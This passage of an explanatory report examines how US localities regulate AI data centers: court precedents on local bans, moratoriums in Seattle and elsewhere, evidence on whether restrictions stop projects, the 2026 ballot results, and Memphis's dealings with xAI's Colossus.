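| Arthur D. Little (Massachusetts, 1985) | Five chemical weapons agents | Upheld | No conflicting federal law, and a debatable danger to neighbors |
| Oakland (federal trial court, 1990) | All nuclear weapons work, including the government's | Mostly struck down | Interference with national defense, and federal laws on nuclear safety and transport |
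| Maui County (Ninth Circuit, 2016) | Growing and testing engineered plants | Struck down | Federal law covered field tests and state law covered the rest |
| Kauai and Hawaii counties (Ninth Circuit, 2016) | Engineered plants and, on Kauai, pesticides | Struck down | State law, and partly federal law for Hawaii County |

The most important question was whether a higher law already covered the subject, because courts struck down preempted bans even when there was good evidence of harm. Maui lost even though Callahan described well-documented risks from engineered crops and noted that in 2006 engineered rice contaminated the American supply and prices fell sharply. State law mattered as much as federal law, since all three Hawaii counties lost at least partly because of state law.

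Courts also asked whether the city was trying to control the federal government. In 2008 Arcata and Eureka, in northern California, barred military recruiters from approaching minors. A federal judge struck down both ordinances, partly because they put federal conduct directly under local control, Courthouse News reported. The Massachusetts court noted, however, that federal immunity from state regulation does not generally extend to companies that supply the government.

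Evidence of a local physical danger helped Cambridge satisfy the state's lenient test for health rules, and Vukasin later used that evidence to distinguish the Cambridge rule from a protest against national policy. Bloomington's superintelligence ordinance could be harder to defend because the feared harm would reach far beyond the city.

A city may also need stronger evidence if it has signed a contract with the developer. Oakland had agreed to freeze its local rules for a cargo terminal, then banned coal from it. In 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Oakland Bulk & Oversized Terminal, LLC v. City of Oakland* that the city had broken the agreement, because its evidence of a health danger was inadequate. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in 2020, according to Fennemore's *Ninth Circuit Finds Oakland's Attempt to Block Coal Shipments Violated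 Development Agreement* (2020).

These decisions carry different weight as precedent. The Cambridge ruling binds only courts in Massachusetts, and the Oakland nuclear ruling came from a single trial judge. The Maui and Kauai opinions bind federal courts throughout the Ninth Circuit, which includes California.

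## What do local rules on data centers require?

Most local rules on data centers either pause new applications while officials write standards, or allow projects under conditions on noise, water and power. A few localities ban data centers outright. Officials usually justify the rules by citing concerns about electricity, water and neighbors. They seldom cite a wish to limit AI, although anger about AI has helped produce the rules. The Seattle council's June 2026 measures are the best example because they are unusually detailed.

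### Seattle's emergency moratorium

In April 2026, news reports revealed that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city-owned electric utility, about building five large data centers. Together the data centers could have drawn 369 MW, about a third of the city's average use. Seattle already had about 30 data centers, all small. The council received thousands of emails, according to Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle* (2026). On June 9 the council voted 9-0 to halt applications for large data centers for a year, and the mayor signed the measure two days later.

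Seattle City Council's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) bars city staff from accepting, processing or approving applications to build a data center with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 20 megawatts (MW), anywhere in the city. The ban also covers converting a building into such a data center and including one in a larger project. The ordinance defines a data center as a facility that mainly houses computers and processes data, generally needs uninterruptible power, and exceeds that capacity. The mayor had originally planned a 10 MW limit, according to Seattle Mayor's Office's *Mayor Wilson identifies initial steps for action on data centers* (2026).

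Facilities that were already operating may still apply to expand by up to 20 MVA each. Councilmember Eddie Lin, the main sponsor, said in the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* that smaller sites process data for 911 call centers, hospitals and cancer research. Adam Willems, a local news editor, said the allowance created a "doomsday scenario," according to The Burner, a Seattle blog. If all 30 or so sites expanded by the full 20 MVA, they would add about 600 MVA, far more than the five proposals that had alarmed residents. Probably few of them have the space or power supply to do that.

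Two other projects escaped the moratorium because of timing. Digital Realty, which rents data center space to other companies, filed plans for a downtown building 11 days before the vote, according to GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI*. That project and a nine-story one in the SODO district can go ahead and would add nearly 100 MW at peak, as Krieg (2026) reported from Seattle Times figures in *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center*. The exception probably comes from Washington's early vesting rule, because the moratorium itself barred staff from processing applications as well as accepting them. The council passed the moratorium as an emergency measure so that it would take effect at once, but it had announced the plan on April 30, which gave developers almost six weeks' notice.

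### The work plan and the resolution

Washington normally limits a moratorium to six months, but allows a year if the locality adopts a work plan for studying the problem, according to *Moratorium Nation*. Seattle's council attached a plan with four deadlines:

- **July 1, 2026.** City Light proposes rates and rules so that other customers do not pay more because of data centers.
- **October 30, 2026.** The water utility does the same for water, and considers cooling with water that is not fit to drink.
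- **January 2027.** The construction department proposes zoning standards, including how far apart data centers should be and how to treat small ones. The council expects to act by March.
- **February 1, 2027.** The sustainability office proposes a framework for community benefits. It covers noise limits, backup generators, labor standards and independently verified public figures on energy and water use, along with possible contributions to housing or daycare.

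The moratorium expires after 365 days unless the council renews it, which it can do for six months at a time. State law requires a hearing and new findings for each renewal but does not limit the number of renewals.

A companion measure, Resolution 32204, directed city departments and the mayor's office to analyze how data centers affect the electrical grid, water use, utility rates, land use, local jobs and public health. Councilmember Bob Kettle amended it to also cover the reliance of government, healthcare and education on existing data centers. The resolution imposes no requirements on developers.

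Seattle City Light adopted the first lasting rules in July. They apply to data centers that request new or expanded service of 10 MVA or more, half the moratorium's threshold. According to the utility's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026), these customers must pay higher rates, cover the full cost of the infrastructure they need, and wait until the utility has enough power to serve them. They must also invest in ways to cut their use during peak demand. The policy covers the utility's whole service area, including parts of several neighboring cities where the moratorium does not apply.

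### Pauses, permits and bans elsewhere

Other localities use the same few instruments, with very different thresholds.

| Instrument | Example | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | Charlotte, North Carolina | June 2026 | New data centers, for 150 days |
| Long pause | Montgomery County, Maryland | Summer 2026 | Sites of 25 MW or more, for 18 months |
| Case-by-case permission | Loudoun County, Virginia | 2025 | New data centers |
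| Utility terms | Seattle City Light | July 2026 | Service of 10 MVA or more |
| Ban by popular vote | Monterey Park, California | June 2026 | All new data centers, permanently |
| Negotiated agreement | Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Late 2025 | Two AI data center campuses |

Charlotte left existing projects alone, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Montgomery County counts the combined demand of grouped facilities, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting a campus into smaller buildings (S&P Global, 2026).

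More large cities adopted moratoriums in the autumn. San Diego's council unanimously passed one in late October (KPBS, 2026, *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers*). San Jose enacted a temporary ban in November while it worked on new standards (Menconi, 2026, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*). Oakland, Milwaukee and Salt Lake City also adopted pauses. California's statute on emergency pauses requires a four-fifths vote and a finding of a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. A pause lasts 45 days at first, and a council can extend it to two years in total.

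Many moratoriums are much less precise than Seattle's. *Moratorium Nation* analyzed 348 texts, about 83% of them on data centers and the rest mostly on energy projects, and found that 59% did not define the use they restricted. Without a definition, a developer could argue that its "colocation center" is not a data center. About 77% had no exemptions, so an official who read one literally might have to refuse a hospital's request to expand its server building. New Orleans, by contrast, let landowners appeal for a $1,000 fee and judged each appeal against six standards, including the project's demands on utilities.

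In Virginia and Pennsylvania, the state's highest court has held that localities cannot adopt development moratoriums. Loudoun County, the world's largest data center market, therefore changed its zoning. Developers there had been able to build data centers in some districts without special approval, and the county now decides case by case. Other localities attach specific conditions to permits or zoning:

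- **Noise.** White County, Indiana, allows generator tests only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m.
- **Water.** White County also requires studies of how much water a project will use.
- **Power.** Warden, Washington, requires written confirmation from the local electric utility that the project meets its requirements.
- **Size.** Renton, Washington, caps data centers at 200,000 square feet.
- **Property values.** White County requires a 20-year guarantee for nearby homeowners.

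The Washington examples come from Bauer (2026), *How Can Local Governments Prepare for Data Centers?*, which also lists Milton, where data centers are prohibited in every zoning district. San Marcos, Texas, has also banned them through zoning, and Fresno, California, has been drafting a long ban.

### Why a voter-passed ban is harder to undo

On June 2, 2026, Monterey Park's voters approved a permanent ban on data centers, with 86% in favor. They were the first in the country to ban them by ballot, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a guide for local officials.

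A moratorium expires on its own, and a council can usually repeal a zoning ban on data centers by passing another ordinance. It might do so after an election changes its majority or a developer makes an attractive offer. Under California's Elections Code, however, only voters can repeal or amend an ordinance that voters adopted, unless the ordinance itself provides otherwise. Monterey Park's voters adopted its ban, so a developer who wants to build a data center there would have to win a citywide vote. Because the ban is a local law, the state legislature could still override it, and a court could strike it down.

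Whether voters can decide on data center zoning depends on the state. In Frederick County, Maryland, residents sought a referendum to cancel a 2,614-acre data center zone, but the state's highest court blocked it because zoning ordinances there are not subject to referendums. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a narrower measure that requires a public vote before the city can offer tax incentives to a data center developer.

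### Agreements with developers

A local government can also negotiate payments and promises that its zoning code does not require. St. Louis combined a negotiated agreement with a conditional-use permit. Under the agreement, the developer would pay $30 per square foot, almost $16 million in total, for environmental justice, infrastructure and inclusion projects. It would also seek no tax breaks and get half its energy from renewable sources within five years of opening. The permit requires cooling water to circulate in a closed loop, noisy equipment to sit behind soundproof barriers, and an outside firm to check the noise each year. It also limits total electricity use to 1.25 times what the computers consume. The agreement was not yet final when the Federation of American Scientists published its guide.

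The guide compares ten agreements and shows how much their details matter. Lancaster's developers promised $20 million, half to a community foundation and half to a clean energy fund, and backed the promise with a letter of credit. They also agreed to use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day. But the agreement sets no decibel limit, and the city can complain about noise only once every two years. The agreement in Pima County, Arizona, lets the developer decide whether to pay the sums it lists.

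Tax breaks can be far larger than community payments. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will receive $18 million for a community fund over the life of its data center project, but will refund an estimated $529 million in taxes over 20 years. The city may still gain, because it expects the project to generate up to $1 billion in property taxes.

Some agreements also limit what the local government can do later. The developer in Frederick County will contribute more than $110 million, and in return the county will freeze its zoning rules for the project during construction. In DeKalb, Illinois, ordinances passed after the project's approval do not apply to the developers unless they agree. If a city signs such a deal and then learns of a new hazard, a court could hold it to the contract, as happened to Oakland with its coal terminal.

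### The reasons officials give

About a quarter of the texts in *Moratorium Nation* contained no findings to justify the pause. The rest cited mostly local effects:

| Reason | Share of 348 moratorium texts |
|---|---|
| Environmental effects | 49.7% |
| Energy and the grid | 49.1% |
| Water | 42.5% |
| Compatibility with nearby land uses | 42.0% |
| Economic or fiscal effects | 39.1% |
| Noise | 26.4% |
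| Property values | 7.2% |

A utility may have to buy expensive electricity and build new lines to serve a large data center, and other customers could end up paying for both. Seattle's separate rate is meant to prevent this.

Water is a concern because many data centers use it for cooling. A large one may need 300,000 to 500,000 gallons a day, though air cooling and closed-loop systems can reduce that considerably. Noise comes from cooling equipment, which runs day and night, and from backup generators.

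Data centers pose a land use problem partly because older zoning codes never mentioned them. A single building can cover 250,000 square feet but employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers, so it does not fit the usual categories of office, warehouse or factory.

Secrecy is a common complaint about how officials approve projects. Developers may ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements during negotiations, which Bauer says increases residents' distrust. Residents and utilities often have no standard figures for checking whether a site's water use matches what its owner promised. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Washington state lawmakers are discussing a ban on nondisclosure agreements between public agencies and data center developers. A similar bill failed in the state senate earlier in 2026 after Amazon and Microsoft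 lobbied against it.

### How often the aim is to limit AI

Local rules that aim to limit AI as such appear to be rare, though no one has published a reliable count. The Federation of American Scientists reviewed 42 local measures and found that the consistent concerns were noise, water and household utility rates. *Moratorium Nation* can't be used to count rules aimed at AI, because a language model sorted the reasons for moratoriums into fixed categories that did not include AI. According to the data's *Codebook*, a moratorium adopted out of fear of AI would have gone under "other."

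Seattle's ordinance mentions AI once, in a finding that the city's technology companies may need more computing as the AI sector grows, which is a reason to allow data centers. Kettle's amendment added AI to the resolution, but only as the source of demand for very large facilities.

Debora Juarez, who sponsored the resolution, went further at the meeting. "This is Seattle's position on AI and data centers," she said, adding that she would halt the development of both if she could. But in the council's official statement that day, she said the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers," which accurately describes what the council did. GeekWire noted that neither Amazon nor Microsoft runs a data center in Seattle, and The Seattle Times' opinion piece *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) called the vote symbolic.

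Much of the political pressure still comes from concern about AI. MLK Labor, a Seattle-area labor council, says in its *Resolution on Data Centers and AI* (2026) that data centers were "generally not controversial" before AI. At the Seattle vote, some people held signs against both data centers and AI layoffs. Local officials told the Federation of American Scientists that opposition had recently spread from particular complaints, such as noise, to data centers in general.

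Officials have a legal reason to leave AI out of the text of local rules. The Cambridge and Oakland weapons cases suggest that a rule based on findings about local harms is easier to defend than one based on a view of national policy. A developer could quote Juarez to argue that Seattle's concern about utilities was a pretext. But courts usually accept a local land use rule if its stated reasons are plausible, so the argument would probably matter little unless a higher law reserved AI policy for the state or federal government.

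Officials who rely on these reasons also have less ground to object once a developer has dealt with them. Seattle measures electrical capacity, so a bank's servers and an AI company's chips count the same. A developer that paid for its own power, recycled its cooling water and quieted its generators would address most of the stated concerns, regardless of which models it trained there.

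## Do local restrictions stop data centers?

Local governments have stopped some data centers, usually by rejecting a particular project or pressuring its developer into withdrawing. There is much weaker evidence that moratoriums and zoning bans stop projects already announced. More than half of the counties with restrictions had no recorded project when they first acted, and some pauses exempted the projects that residents were angry about. The largest study of the question found less construction where localities acted early, but most of the difference disappeared when it compared projects of the same age.

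### How many places have acted

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 local restrictions on data centers between January 2017 and October 2026, in 445 of the country's 3,222 counties and county equivalents. Localities adopted 534 of them in 2026. By October, only 19 had expired and six had been repealed. A county counts if any city, town or township inside it has acted, so much of the land in those 445 counties remains open to developers.

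Miklian, a professor at the University of Oslo, matched the restrictions in *Moratorium Nation* to 2,191 data center projects from four public sources, including Epoch AI and federal air permit records. The restriction counts are approximate. Bommarito, who created *Moratorium Nation*, used AI research agents to collect the documents, and 234 of the 603 records still needed checking against their sources. The systematic search ran from May to July 2026, so it may have missed some older and very recent restrictions. Bommarito also runs one of the project databases that Miklian used and publishes a guide for residents who want to fight a data center.

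Local efforts to pause data centers have clearly grown rapidly. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause them.

### Most counties acted before they had a project

Of the 445 counties, 256 (57.5%) had no recorded data center project, past or future. Another 147 had a project by the month of their first restriction, nine got their first project later, and the remaining 33 had unclear dates. Most restrictions are therefore precautions, and no one can yet say how many developers they have discouraged from applying.

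Counties with a recorded project were still more likely to have restrictions (27%) than those without one (10%). Localities tended to act quickly. Among counties where Miklian could date the first project announcement, 33 adopted their first restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five, nine in the following six months, and 12 in the second year.

Miklian then compared counties within the same calendar month to account for the national surge in 2026. An announcement raised a county's monthly chance of adopting its first restriction by 1.76 percentage points during the first six months, and by half a point or less after that. The early increase is large compared with the average monthly rate of first restrictions, which was about one county in 1,000.

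Councils may also have learned from one another. In July 2026 Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data center applications. Seven weeks later Waterloo, in another Iowa county, adopted its own pause after residents learned that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. Miklian found that counties were somewhat more likely to act after a county with the same opposition group had done so, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

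Local news helped residents find out about projects. Journalists had reported on a project by the month it entered the records in 60% of counties with at least three local outlets, compared with 40% of counties with fewer. But counties with and without this early coverage later adopted restrictions at nearly the same rate.

### What happened to projects after a restriction

To see whether restrictions stopped construction, Miklian looked at 898 projects with a known announcement month. In 110 cases, some government in the project's county had adopted a restriction in that month or the next five. The study's totals give the following picture for October 2026:

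| Status | Early restriction in the county (110 projects) | All other projects (788) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction started | 18 (16%) | 370 (47%) |
| Cancelled | 24 (22%) | 71 (9%) |
| Announced only | 68 (62%) | 347 (44%) |

Much of the large gap in construction reflects the age of the projects. Localities adopted almost nine-tenths of all restrictions in 2026, so few older projects could have faced one within six months of being announced. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those 86 had at most ten months to break ground. The other group includes many older projects that had much longer.

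Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size in megawatts. The gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95% confidence interval ran from 16.75 points less construction to 1.99 points more, so the data are consistent with either a substantial reduction or no effect. Other time windows gave similar results, and every interval included zero. Miklian's introduction nevertheless describes restrictions from the first six months as the most likely to halt construction, which the estimates suggest but do not establish.

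Developers cancelled a larger share of the restricted projects, even though those projects had existed for less time. This seems to be stronger evidence that restrictions stop data centers, but the order of events weakens it. Of the 24 cancelled projects, the restriction came before the cancellation in eight, in the same month in six, and after it in ten. Problems with financing or grid connections can also end a project before a council acts.

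A local restriction may contribute to a project's cancellation even before it passes, because a developer may withdraw when it sees the restriction coming. In Monterey Park, the investment firm HMC StratCap withdrew its proposal in March 2026 and said it would not take part in the ballot fight, according to Governing. Voters passed the city's ban in June.

The study may also understate the effect on projects that a rule covers. It matched projects and restrictions by county, but a city's moratorium does not apply outside the city limits. Only 39 of the 175 pairings Miklian found between a restricted project and a local rule involved a rule written by a county government. Independence, Missouri, exempted a project by the AI cloud company Nebius from its pause, yet the study counted that project as restricted. Excluding the project increased the estimated gap slightly, to 8.8 points, but the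 interval still included zero.

Some of this uncertainty should resolve with time, because most of the restricted projects had neither started nor been cancelled by October 2026, and Miklian could follow only 15 of them for a full year.

### Why organized opposition did not help

Construction had started on 17 of 71 projects in counties where opposition to data centers was recorded before the first restriction, but on only one of 39 in counties without such opposition. Miklian had expected restrictions to work best where residents had already organized.

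This gap remained after adjusting for age and size. Restricted projects were only 1.35 points less likely to have started than unrestricted ones where there had been earlier opposition, but 20.16 points less likely where there had been none. The interval for the difference between the two groups, 6.67 to 31.12 points, excludes zero.

Miklian suggests that timing may explain this. A permit application gives residents something concrete to oppose, but by the time they have organized and persuaded the council, a pause that covers only new applications may come too late to stop it. A council that acts before anyone protests may have a pause in place before the developer applies. This fits the rules on vested rights, which generally favor developers who file or build early.

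The data are too weak to confirm the explanation. Fifteen of the 18 restricted projects that started have no known start month, and two of the other three started before the restriction. Some residents may have organized because they could already see construction, so a later pause could not have prevented it from starting. The records of opposition are also poor. When language models checked 100 entries from one tracker against their sources, they found full support for the named group in only seven and partial support in ten. Some counties listed as having no opposition may have had opposition that no one recorded.

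### Birmingham paused the next project

A pause can leave out the project that helped provoke it, as happened in Birmingham, Alabama. On January 29, 2026, Nebius applied for a permit to turn a former bank operations center into a multibillion-dollar AI data center, according to Yellowhammer News' *Permit filed for multibillion-dollar, 75-acre data center in Birmingham*. Residents worried about this and other large proposals in the region.

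On March 3 the city council voted unanimously to stop taking applications for data centers of 20 MW or more for 180 days. Bowser reported in *The Birmingham Times* that the pause did not apply to the Nebius project or to an expansion by another company, DC BLOX, both of which were already in the permit process. Later that month, well over 100 people filled the council chamber, an overflow room and the lobby for a zoning board meeting about the Nebius site, according to local public radio station WBHM (2026).

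The city used the pause to write permanent rules, which the council passed 6-3 in June. A large data center must now meet 20 conditions, including a site of at least five acres, a 500-foot distance from residential districts, closed-loop cooling, and noise studies before and after construction. In April, a city official said the rules would not apply to existing data centers or to those seeking permits, according to the Alabama Political Reporter (2026).

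Many residents thought Birmingham's new data center rules made future projects harder to fight. An earlier draft had required a special exception, meaning case-by-case approval with a public hearing, even for projects that met every condition, but the council dropped that requirement. One resident said, "Under this version the next hyperscaler simply files a permit" (Blevins, 2026, *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*). Hunter Garrison, a city sustainability official, argued that requiring a special exception for projects that met every rule could expose the city to claims of arbitrary zoning. Garrison also said the city could not ban data centers.

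The pause therefore gave the city time to write standards, which was its official purpose, but it did not help residents who wanted to stop Nebius.

### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 cities, towns and other jurisdictions across eight states decided 42 questions specifically about data centers. Miklian found that they chose the restrictive side every time. Support for that side ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%.

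| Type of question | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Binding bans, moratoriums or conditions on developers | 26 | All passed |
| Binding permission for a development or its terms | 6 | All failed |
| Advisory, in favor of restrictions | 3 | All passed |
| Advisory, in favor of development | 7 | All failed |

Opposition crossed party lines. Miklian could match 38 of the 39 jurisdictions to the 2024 presidential vote, and 29 of them had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote, 79.7% of voters supported restriction. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%, 82.4% did.

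Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections, counted 41 local measures in ten states and found one exception. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected extra reviews for large developments by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Miklian probably left Harwood out because its measure covered other industries too. The measure would not have affected the large data center that Applied Digital was already building there, and the mayor argued that the reviews would be too expensive for a small city.

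The ballot results do not represent national opinion, since measures tend to reach the ballot where a dispute already exists. But *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 76% of voters in an NBC News exit poll said they would oppose having a data center built where they live.

Not all of the votes will stop a project. The ten advisory results are not binding, and most of the binding measures set rules for future development. The most direct refusals were in Wilmington, Ohio, where voters rejected four rezonings. In Piqua, Ohio, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a Meta data center of up to 1,400 MW, but removing officials does not by itself cancel what they approved.

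Voters in Mandan, North Dakota, will decide on December 15 whether to prohibit data centers that use 25 MW or more. The measure responds to a site that the company Stark Power has planned but not begun to build, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). A ban would test whether voters can stop a specific project before it has its permits.

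### How much investment has been blocked

Several organizations claim that local opposition has a much larger effect. The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reported that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in three months. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that Data Center Watch counted 45 such projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, more than half of the large projects it had started tracking in that period.

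Other counts are narrower. The news site Heatmap found 25 projects cancelled over local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Relae counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). The broadest count comes from Industrial Info Resources, a firm that sells data on industrial projects. Egan, writing for the firm, put the total at 112 cancelled or delayed projects.

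| Producer | Period | Projects | Reported size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | 4,700 MW | Cancelled over local opposition |
| Industrial Info Resources | Planned starts from 2025 to 2027 | 112 | $58 billion | Cancelled or delayed, with causes not separated |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
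| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped after community opposition |

The totals differ mainly because they count different things. Data Center Watch counts delayed projects along with those that will never be built, so its quarterly counts are several times higher than Relae's. The rows cannot be added together because the same project could appear in several of them.

The dollar figures are the least reliable. They count planned investment that developers announce before they have secured financing, power or customers, and some of the projects might have failed anyway. Data Center Watch, which describes its research as objective and nonpartisan, sells its project-level data to customers interested in political risk. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check its totals, and customers are more likely to pay for a report about a serious threat.

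Of the 16 projects in Relae's breakdown, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, judged in March 2026 that protests and denials of particular projects had been more disruptive than moratoriums. Unlike a denial, a moratorium often applies only to later projects.

### Where refused projects go

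If refused projects often move elsewhere, a locality can keep a data center out without reducing the number that companies build. The clearest evidence of such moves would be a list of named projects that one place refused and another accepted. Miklian mentions that developers have relocated projects but does not say how many, and did not follow refused projects to new sites. The industry totals show only that a project stopped.

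Local restrictions may well push many projects elsewhere. Developers can build in many places, and 86% of counties had no recorded restriction in October 2026, although far fewer have enough land and power for the largest sites. Heatmap found no cancellations over local opposition in Texas in 2025, despite the many projects planned there, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Most cancellations that year were in states served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, such as Virginia and Indiana. A developer refused in Indiana could look to Texas, where counties have little power to block projects.

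Miklian argues that a company's threat to build elsewhere stops working when residents do not want the project. The company can use the threat to win tax breaks from a council that hopes for investment, but opponents get what they want if the company leaves. Each locality therefore has a reason to refuse the project without considering where it will go next.

Developers may have fewer easy alternatives than before. In Miklian's data, five first restrictions came in the 54 monthly observations that followed action by a neighboring county with the same opposition group. That rate is far higher than usual, but it is based on very few cases. Texas also became a less dependable alternative in September 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits.

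## What did Memphis control when a frontier developer built there?

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus supercomputers in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok chatbot. The company's arrival became public in June 2024, and its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, is now the largest on Epoch AI's list of data centers. Local bodies ruled on an air permit and a land sale, supplied water and electricity, and chose how to spend some of the company's taxes. They made most of these decisions after the first computers were running, and none dealt with xAI's models. In October 2026 the city council paused new data centers for 135 days, after a longer pause failed on a tied vote.

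### How xAI arrived

Residents learned about the project on June 5, 2024, when the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced it. Leaders of the Chamber and of Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility, had signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to Smart City Memphis, a local blog. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the news also surprised council members and environmental agencies.

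The project still needed agreement from some public bodies, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power producer that supplies MLGW, but it didn't need a council vote. Councilwoman Rhonda Logan later said that Musk could build in Memphis only because the land was already zoned for industry. A request for tax breaks would also have involved local officials, but xAI did not ask for any, according to Route Fifty's *Inside the Memphis Chamber of Commerce's push for Elon Musk's xAI* (2025).

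Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025, seven months after the announcement, Colossus had 100,000 specialized chips and xAI was planning for a million. Residents had one chance to hear from the company in person, at a health department hearing that April. An xAI executive read a statement and left before the public comments began.

When Memphis's council learned about Colossus, the company had a suitable building site and needed nothing more from the council to start, whereas Seattle's council heard about its five proposed data centers early enough to pause them.

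### Power, water and taxes

The city had more influence over utilities. In January 2025 MLGW's chief executive warned the council that the area might not have enough power for a million chips. By that summer xAI was spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, according to Fortune.

The council had a vote on the recycling plant because xAI needed its approval to buy the land. Skeptical members blocked the first attempt in February 2025, but the council later approved the sale, as Hardiman reported in *City Council approves land sale to xAI*. In 2026 the company said the plant was no longer a priority. Some members felt misled about who would operate it, although MLGW's chief executive thought the company still seemed committed, according to the Memphis Flyer. In March, xAI bought more than 25 million gallons of water from MLGW, or about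 800,000 gallons a day, which is a lot even for a large data center. Once the council had approved the sale, it seems to have had little power to make the company build the plant.

The city's clearest gain was tax revenue. xAI gets no tax breaks, and the city has committed 25% of the revenue from the company to communities within five miles of the site. For fiscal year 2026, officials proposed spending $3.3 million on nine projects, including $1.4 million for home repairs and other housing help.

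### A year of turbines without permits

xAI installed as many as 35 gas turbines beside the first Colossus to power it. The turbines emit formaldehyde and smog-forming gases in an area that already fails national smog standards. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that none had a permit or pollution controls at first, and that xAI applied for permits about six months after it started running them.

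The federal Clean Air Act generally requires a permit before a company builds a large source of air pollution, and in Memphis the Shelby County Health Department issues these permits. The department held that the turbines did not need one because they were temporary, and it allowed them for up to 364 days. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, released thermal images showing more than 30 turbines running. The department still did not intervene, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

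The turbines also made the city's utility less able to limit xAI's growth. A utility can make a data center wait for electricity, as Seattle City Light now does, but a company that generates its own power does not have to wait. The county's air permit was therefore probably the strongest local control over how fast xAI could expand, but the department chose not to use it for the first year.

### The county's permit and the appeal

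On July 2, 2025, the department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines, which could generate up to 247 MW. The permit expires on January 2, 2027, so the company will presumably need a renewal or a new permit to keep running them. The main conditions, according to Particle.news' *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site* and the Tri-State Defender, were:

- **Equipment.** Each turbine must have a catalytic system that removes nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog.
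- **Emission limits.** The permit caps nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, fine particles and other pollutants.
- **Startups.** The company may start and stop the turbines only a certain number of times a year.
- **Records.** The company must report twice a year and keep five years of monitoring data.

A satellite image from the previous day showed at least 24 turbines on the site, nine more than the permit covered, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The Greater Memphis Chamber called the 15 permanent turbines emergency backup and credited the city's "business-friendly regulatory environment" for the approval. Opponents said the permit allowed xAI to run them around the clock. Both could be right, because a permit can allow more than a company plans to do.

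The law center appealed two weeks later on behalf of the NAACP and a local environmental group, Young, Gifted & Green. The groups argued that the department had wrongly treated the temporary turbines as "nonroad engines," a category that normally covers construction equipment and small generators. The Clean Air Act excludes turbines that large from the category, according to the NAACP (2025). The groups also argued that the department should not have classified the site as a new minor source of pollution. Because the site was already running turbines, they said, it needed a permit for a major modification, which comes with stricter oversight.

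The appeal went to the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board, whose members the two local mayors appoint. The board dismissed it 6-1 on December 15, 2025, after a seven-hour hearing. The department's lawyers said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told them that temporary turbines did not need permits, and xAI's lawyer called the law "clear as mud." xAI had also removed the temporary turbines by then, which helped its case. The Memphis Flyer reported that one member said the decision was hard for a citizen board.

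On January 15, 2026, the EPA restated that such turbines do need permits. The opponents wrote to the board again, asking it to make the department change its policy. By then, the temporary turbines that had powered Colossus at the first site were already gone.

The county therefore got pollution controls and regular reports for the permanent turbines, but it didn't slow the company during its first year. The county's reading of the law may have been an honest mistake if the EPA gave it the advice its lawyers described. The board could have examined that reading but dismissed the appeal without ruling on the question.

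### A power plant across the state line

xAI kept the computers for Colossus 2 in Memphis and put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line. Shelby County had no authority there, although the plant is less than ten miles from the Memphis neighborhood that had opposed the first turbines.

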